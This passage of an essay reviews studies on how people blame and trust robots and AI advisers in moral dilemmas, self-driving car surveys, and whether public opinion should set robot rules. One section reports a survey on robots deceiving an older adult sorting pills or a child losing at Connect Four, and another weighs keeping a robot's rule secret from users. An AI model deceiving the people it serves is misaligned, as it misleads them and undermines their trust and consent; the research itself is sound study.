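Of the three original differences, only the one in blame has held up reasonably well. In a later series of studies by Scheutz and Malle with more than 3,000 Americans, cited by Komatsu and colleagues, this difference was small on average and appeared only when the man or the robot left the train alone. In their repetitions of the 2015 study, participants were no more willing to permit the sacrifice when a robot made it than when a man did. The difference in wrongness has mostly disappeared too. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz looked for it in three experiments with almost 2,000 people and didn't reliably find it.

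The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three rows come from Malle and Scheutz's experiments and the last two from those by Komatsu and colleagues.

| Participants and robot | Man makes the sacrifice | Man refrains | Robot makes the sacrifice | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, picture of a mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| US, robot described in words only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
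| US, mechanical robot, different way of stopping the train | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Japan, described in words only | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Japan and US, described in words only | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, people blamed the robot more than the man for refraining. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a man might be reluctant to kill somebody, but find it harder to imagine a robot's reasons.

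In the last two rows, however, the robot got more blame for making the sacrifice than for refraining, just as the man did. A robot built to attract as little blame as possible would let the four miners die in those cases.

The table leaves out Malle and Scheutz's second experiment, which had 941 participants and did not reproduce the effect. Both the man and the robot got considerably more blame for switching the train. Even in the first experiment, the effect disappeared when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. Because the result depends on a few words, it is a poor basis for a rule about whom a robot may kill.

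### Appearance and culture

Malle and Scheutz illustrated the same story with either a mechanical or a humanlike robot. Only the mechanical robot's pattern of blame differed from the man's. Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that people accept the sacrifice more readily from machines that look like machines, but the direct comparison between the two robots is weaker evidence. In the first experiment, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for refraining than for acting, and the humanlike one 10.3 points less, but the difference between the robots was not statistically significant.

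*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) reports a different pattern, in which people condemned utilitarian decisions less when a human or a robot that didn't look creepy made them. Appearance probably matters, but designers can't yet predict which decisions people will accept from a robot with a given appearance.

Komatsu and colleagues ran one experiment in Japan and the United States at the same time. Japanese participants were more willing to permit the sacrifice for a robot (50.6%) than for a man (39.7%), while Americans barely distinguished between the two (54.8% and 56.8%). Participants in both countries blamed a robot that refrained more than a man who refrained, although the American difference wasn't significant on its own. The difference was clearest among people who had called the sacrifice permissible and then learned that it didn't happen. In both countries, they blamed the robot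 almost 17 points more than the man.

About a quarter of the American participants and a fifth of the Japanese participants rejected the idea of judging a robot morally, or shifted the blame to its designers. Komatsu and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, which makes sense for comparing robots with humans. But a care home has to take such people into account, because they are the most likely to blame the manufacturer or the home.

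Other research is less consistent. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the experiments reported in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people who read a trolley problem judged an AI more harshly than a human, whichever choice it made.

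### Advisers who recommend a sacrifice

People may expect a machine to weigh lives but still not want it to. In the nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind.

Myers and Everett (2025) studied trust in advisers among 2,604 people in the United Kingdom in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. In the first of four studies, participants read a dilemma, gave their own answer, and then saw advice from a human or an AI. The utilitarian adviser recommended killing one person for the greater good. The other adviser rejected this, saying that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

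In some of the dilemmas, killing one person was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. In others, the death was a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Participants themselves favoured the sacrifice 70.3% of the time in the side-effect cases and 42.3% of the time in the means cases.

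In research by Myers and Everett, participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones when a death was the means of saving others, but more when it was a side effect. Part of this pattern arose because people trust advisers who share their opinion. After Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, trust in utilitarian advisers was lower in both kinds of case.

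The second study added dilemmas about helping strangers instead of people close to you. In one, an engineer can spend a week building houses for a charity or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. Only 21.9% of answers favoured the impartial option, and participants trusted advisers less for recommending it. In these dilemmas, adjusting for participants' agreement with the adviser removed the difference in trust. People may therefore distrust a robot that leaves its owner to help a needier stranger because they disagree with its choice, whereas a robot willing to harm Ruth for the other residents' benefit may make them doubt its character.

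In the last study, 377 people compared four advisers on whether a man should kill one colleague to save either five or about a thousand others from a bomb. Almost half the participants (48.5%) picked the adviser who always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI. Participants put the most trust in the adviser who always advised against killing, ahead of one who advised against it to save five people but recommended it to save a thousand.

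Myers and Everett conclude that consistency increases trust. That seems only partly right, because people trusted the consistent utilitarian adviser about as much as the one that changed its answer when a thousand lives were at stake. They most trusted the adviser that kept to a limit regardless of the numbers. This gives even a utilitarian designer a reason to consider a filter that rules out certain actions, instead of a large penalty on them.

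### How people can expect what they distrust

These results are compatible with the Malle experiments because the comparisons are different. Malle and colleagues compared a robot with a man who made the same decision, while Myers and Everett's result about utilitarians compares advisers who recommend different decisions. People expect estate agents to exaggerate but don't trust them more for it. Someone could also expect a robot to sacrifice one person for several, think slightly worse of it than of a man if it doesn't, and still not trust it if it does.

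Judgements also depend on the type of dilemma. Most people favour the sacrifice when the death is a side effect, as the miner's is when the train changes tracks. In Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, participants even rated whoever switched the train higher on qualities such as trustworthiness and intelligence. People distrust utilitarians more when those utilitarians would use a person as a means, which Nozick's constraints also forbid.

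How people judge a robot may also depend on its job. Myers and Everett describe earlier research with 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Political leaders lost trust if they endorsed harming some people for the greater good, but gained it if they endorsed helping everyone impartially. In another study, people thought the same impartiality made someone a worse friend. People may judge a robot that allocates ambulances more like a leader, and one that keeps someone company more like a friend.

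A machine's manner can also affect how people judge it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice.

### Pills and Connect Four

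More robots will have opportunities to flatter people than will have to choose between miners. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked about deception in two situations. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deception might keep them engaged when they get frustrated. In the other, a child is losing at the board game Connect Four, and a robot or an adult could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat.

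Chen and colleagues got answers from 100 ordinary adults online and from 22 of the 30 ethics experts they invited. The ordinary adults gave their own opinions, while the experts applied utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics to each case. The experts could also answer "uncertain".

When the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, ordinary adults were less willing to accept deception about the pills than in the game. The experts' answers showed the same difference under every theory except social justice theory. When each person had made only one mistake, the experts' answers differed significantly only under the ethics of care, and the difference in the ordinary adults' answers just missed statistical significance.

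Ordinary adults and experts therefore both seem to think that deception is harder to justify when a mistake could be fatal. Utilitarianism easily explains this, but the answers followed the same pattern under Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, so the survey can't show that people were reasoning as utilitarians. It also didn't test whether the two groups differed.

The sample is small, and Chen and colleagues excluded the "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the experts' answers about the pills and 38% of those about the game. The ethics-of-care result has a p-value of 0.03125, which is exactly what the test gives if only six experts answered the two situations differently, all in the same direction. The situations also differ in the person's age, the danger and the kind of deception, so any of these could explain the result. Still, the survey gives a designer some reason not to assume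 that people who accept a robot losing a board game on purpose would also accept it praising badly sorted pills.

### A car for other people to buy

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys of 1,928 Americans about self-driving cars. In one survey, 76% thought it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Participants would rather buy a car that protected its passengers, even though they considered the self-sacrificing one more moral. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59% if the government didn't regulate this choice, and 21% if the law required cars to minimise deaths.

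A utilitarian can't ignore that drop. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent another 100. If 59% of people buy cars without the rule and 21% buy cars with it, adding the rule reduces the number of deaths prevented each year from 5,900 to about 2,100. Surveys predict purchases poorly, but the rule saves so few extra lives that even a small fall in sales would lead to more deaths than the rule prevents.

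Later studies suggest that self-driving cars may also change people's standards. Tripat Gill reported in 2020 that people found it more permissible to harm a pedestrian for their own protection when a self-driving car did it than when they were driving. They put some of the responsibility on the car, as Sharkey feared people would do with "ethical" robots.

The largest survey, the *Moral Machine* experiment (2018), collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world. Respondents tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. But they had to choose who would die. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people ask for equal treatment instead, the great majority wanted self-driving cars to ignore gender, age and social status.

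### From the trolley to the corridor

Dilemmas are still useful because researchers cannot ethically stage a fatal accident to see whom bystanders blame. Komatsu and colleagues also point out that a dilemma makes people consider two conflicting norms. Robots will face such conflicts, though rarely in the form of a train dilemma.

However, people may react differently to a robot they meet in person. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory study in which participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot, although people online had been more willing to punish one. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues asked people to choose between letting five mice get an electric shock and giving it to one mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did.

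The stories also state exactly what will happen, but Tom sees only that the robot grabbed him and can't tell whether he would have fallen. If nine grabs in ten are unnecessary, he may distrust a robot whose rule he would have approved in a questionnaire. Once it has caught him a few times, though, he might forgive it more than a survey would suggest. Researchers could learn more by following residents for several months and recording when they refuse the robot's help or switch it off. Myers and Everett acknowledge that they don't know whether people would use an artificial adviser in practice.

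### Whether opinion should set the rules

One argument for following public opinion is democratic. People who share corridors and roads with robots bear the risks, and engineers have no special authority to decide whose risk should increase. This is presumably why the designers of the Munich car planner want its weights to come from a social consensus. A consequentialist can add that people are more likely to accept and use robots whose rules they helped to choose.

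A car manufacturer that followed the results of the *Moral Machine* survey would have programmed its cars to kill old people rather than young ones, largely because the survey gave respondents no way to ask for equal treatment. Germany's ethics commission had already forbidden distinctions by age, and it was right not to wait for a public vote. Even an accurate survey can record people's prejudices, and their answers may conflict, as when they approve of a car they wouldn't buy.

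Myers and Everett worry that developers who want people to trust an adviser will give it more popular opinions, even if its advice gets worse. A utilitarian would treat popular opinion as evidence of how people will react, and sometimes of what is good for them, but not as the standard for what is right. If a rule frightens residents because they misunderstand it, their fear still counts, but explaining the rule may be better than changing it.

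On this view, if outcome-maximising robots did the most good but people distrusted them, a designer might do best to build them and keep their rule secret. Sidgwick accepted that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bernard Williams called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the way colonial officials ruled. Secrecy is unlikely to last in a care home, because thousands of robots running the same program would soon reveal the rule. Even if nobody found out, Ruth would live under a rule she had no chance to refuse.

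Tom can consent to a risk that only he bears. When a robot shifts risk from one person to another, neither can consent for both. A public decision therefore seems fairer than leaving it to the manufacturer, provided the majority can't vote away protections such as the ban on ranking people by age. Surveys are still useful for finding out which rules people will resent. The designer then has to ask why, because people may have noticed a harm the robot doesn't count.
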